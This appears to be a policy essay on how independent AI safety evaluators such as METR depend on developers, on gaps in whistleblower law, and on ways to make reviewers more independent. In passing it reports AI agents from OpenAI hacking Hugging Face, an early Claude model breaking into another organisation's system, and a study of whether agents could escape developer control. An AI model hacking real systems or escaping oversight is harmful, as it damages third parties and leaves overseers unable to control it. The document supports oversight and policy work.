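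An evaluator can also become involved by giving advice. In a review of OpenAI's methods for assessing its gpt-oss models, METR (2025) counted 8 of its 17 recommendations as implemented, including 5 of the 6 most urgent. OpenAI did not share the thresholds it used to decide whether a risk was high. If the methods later proved inadequate, METR might have to criticise a procedure it had helped improve.

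METR obtained more freedom in early 2026, when it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies could not veto the final publication. But any company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its choices.

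METR takes no payment for this work, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Of the 15 model evaluations the paper lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a closed model before release, so it still depends on the developer even if it refuses payment.

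This dependence has not prevented public criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the claim because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, which lets readers see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded.

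METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the confidential evidence behind its judgement, which included five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a list helps readers see how much an endorsement covers.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. METR (2026) says that three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, without payment from OpenAI. They concentrated on one week in July and did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems or the quality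 of OpenAI's investigation. A redaction statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text mentions it.

Collecting material for a reviewer can uncover problems before the reviewer reads any of it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real systems, and found three. In August, while collecting material for METR, it came across a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, SecurityWeek reports. That batch contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

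METR was now investigating an incident that involved a version of a model it had already assessed. The incident did not contradict METR's judgement in May, which concerned automated research, not hacking. But few evaluators get this kind of access, so one of them will probably eventually have to investigate a failure that its own earlier review should have caught.

### Gaps in the law

An evaluator's staff may have less legal protection than the developer's own employees. California's general whistleblower law and SB 53 cover employees but not contractors. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations from retaliation, even for taking part in a government investigation. A contractor who works full-time for one developer for a long time might persuade a court that they count as an employee, but someone who visits for six days probably could not.

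The federal bill would protect independent contractors. But as Gitau and colleagues point out, a researcher at an evaluation organisation is usually its employee and has no contract of her own with the developer. She could discover that a developer had reported only its favourable results and still not be covered by the bill. Some evaluators work through unpaid partnerships, and their position is even less certain.

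Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has been given access by a developer, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to information about its safety. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract. The developer could then be liable for pressing an evaluation organisation to punish one of its researchers.

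Since 2013, US law has protected employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud against shareholders, but officials initially applied it narrowly. They dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later included subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that the law also covers employees of a public company's contractors. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, an evaluator's employee might be able to use this law if a false safety claim also misled investors, although an unpaid evaluator may not count as a contractor.

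Independent testers have no contract to lose or endorsement to defend, but many companies' terms of service forbid the kinds of testing that reveal safety flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how companies can ban such testers or threaten them with legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in the public interest. Software security researchers already have similar protection. The report also recommends rules on how testers should warn developers before publishing, because the same flaw may exist in several companies' models.

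### Comparing ways to make reviewers more independent

Most of the measured evidence comes from auditing.

| Design | What it changes for the reviewer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through a third party | The developer no longer controls the reviewer's income | Auditing only: large effect in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Rotation | The next reviewer has no earlier endorsement to defend | Auditing only: new auditors find old errors sooner, but may know less |
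| Second reviewer | Silence becomes riskier | Auditing, mainly Gujarat's back-checks; one suggestive case at Anthropic |
| Right to publish | The developer cannot veto criticism | No measured effect; METR has published criticism |
| Duty to report to a regulator | The reviewer cannot keep a finding between himself and the developer | Auditing only: not enough in Gujarat when nobody checked |
| Protection for correcting one's own report | Admitting a mistake costs less | No test on reviewers; immunity for pilots is the nearest comparison |

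Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would help set it up. A shared fund would make a reviewer less dependent on any one company, but developers could still favour lenient reviewers if they ran the fund. In Gujarat, the factories did not control the money or choose their auditors. An AI fund would also have to guarantee access to models, since METR depends on developers for access even when they don't pay it.

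Rotating reviewers could be difficult while so few organisations have the skills and security to test unreleased models. A second reviewer could instead repeat a random sample of the first reviewer's tests. The first reviewer would keep their knowledge of the company, and the developer would not know in advance which results the second would check. This would cost more than a single review, but repeating one test in five would cost much less than repeating them all.

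Requiring reviewers to report to a regulator could make developers more cautious about what they show them, just as large rewards for reporting can lead managers to hide defects from their staff. The requirement would therefore work better if reviewers also had a right to see complete test records. A right to publish would also work better with this access, since it is of little use if the developer can decide what the reviewer knows.

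Auditing standards could define these rights. A Canadian government proposal, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, would have evaluators disclose as much as possible by default, including enough for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. An evaluator whose contract lets the developer redact its findings might be unable to comply. Another proposal sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the developer. According to the security firm RockCyber, the proposal recommends the first level for all developers of the most advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because the top two levels are not yet feasible.

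Developers describe outside review more cautiously. The Frontier Model Forum presents it as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and bring in missing expertise "where appropriate". This wording lets developers decide when a review is needed, so they may be least likely to request one when they have something to hide.

### What would help the reviewer in the example

The reviewer knew that one test number was missing, and he accepted the engineer's explanation that the test was obsolete. Before endorsing the report, he could have asked for the test record or stated that he had not seen it. METR's lists of what it did and did not examine serve a similar purpose. If he had recorded the gap, a later discovery would have been less embarrassing, and customers would have known that something was missing.

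After the release, paying the reviewer through an independent fund would probably help him most. With the payoffs used earlier, he would speak up once the chance of exposure reached 18%, rather than 64%. If the fund also promised not to penalise prompt corrections, and this cut the damage to his reputation from 20 to 5, that threshold would fall below 5%. If the company still controlled his future work, the same promise would lower the threshold only to 50%.

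A second reviewer or an independent tester might discover the failure by asking the released model for help with a cyberattack, without seeing any internal documents. If the first reviewer expected this, he would have more reason to correct himself before they did. The engineer's false answer would help the reviewer explain his mistake, so he should keep a copy, but he would still have to say why he had not asked for proof.

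He could qualify for protection under the federal bill if he is a self-employed contractor, but probably not if he is an employee of an evaluation firm, unless Congress adopts the proposed amendment. California's laws would not protect him from the AI company in either case. The European rules described earlier cover contractors and suppliers, but only when they report breaches of EU law.

A reviewer who endorsed the report in good faith should keep his place in the fund if he withdraws the endorsement within, say, ten days of learning about the failed test. This protection should not cover reviewers who knew about the failure when they signed. Otherwise, reviewers could sell false endorsements and withdraw them once the developer had paid.
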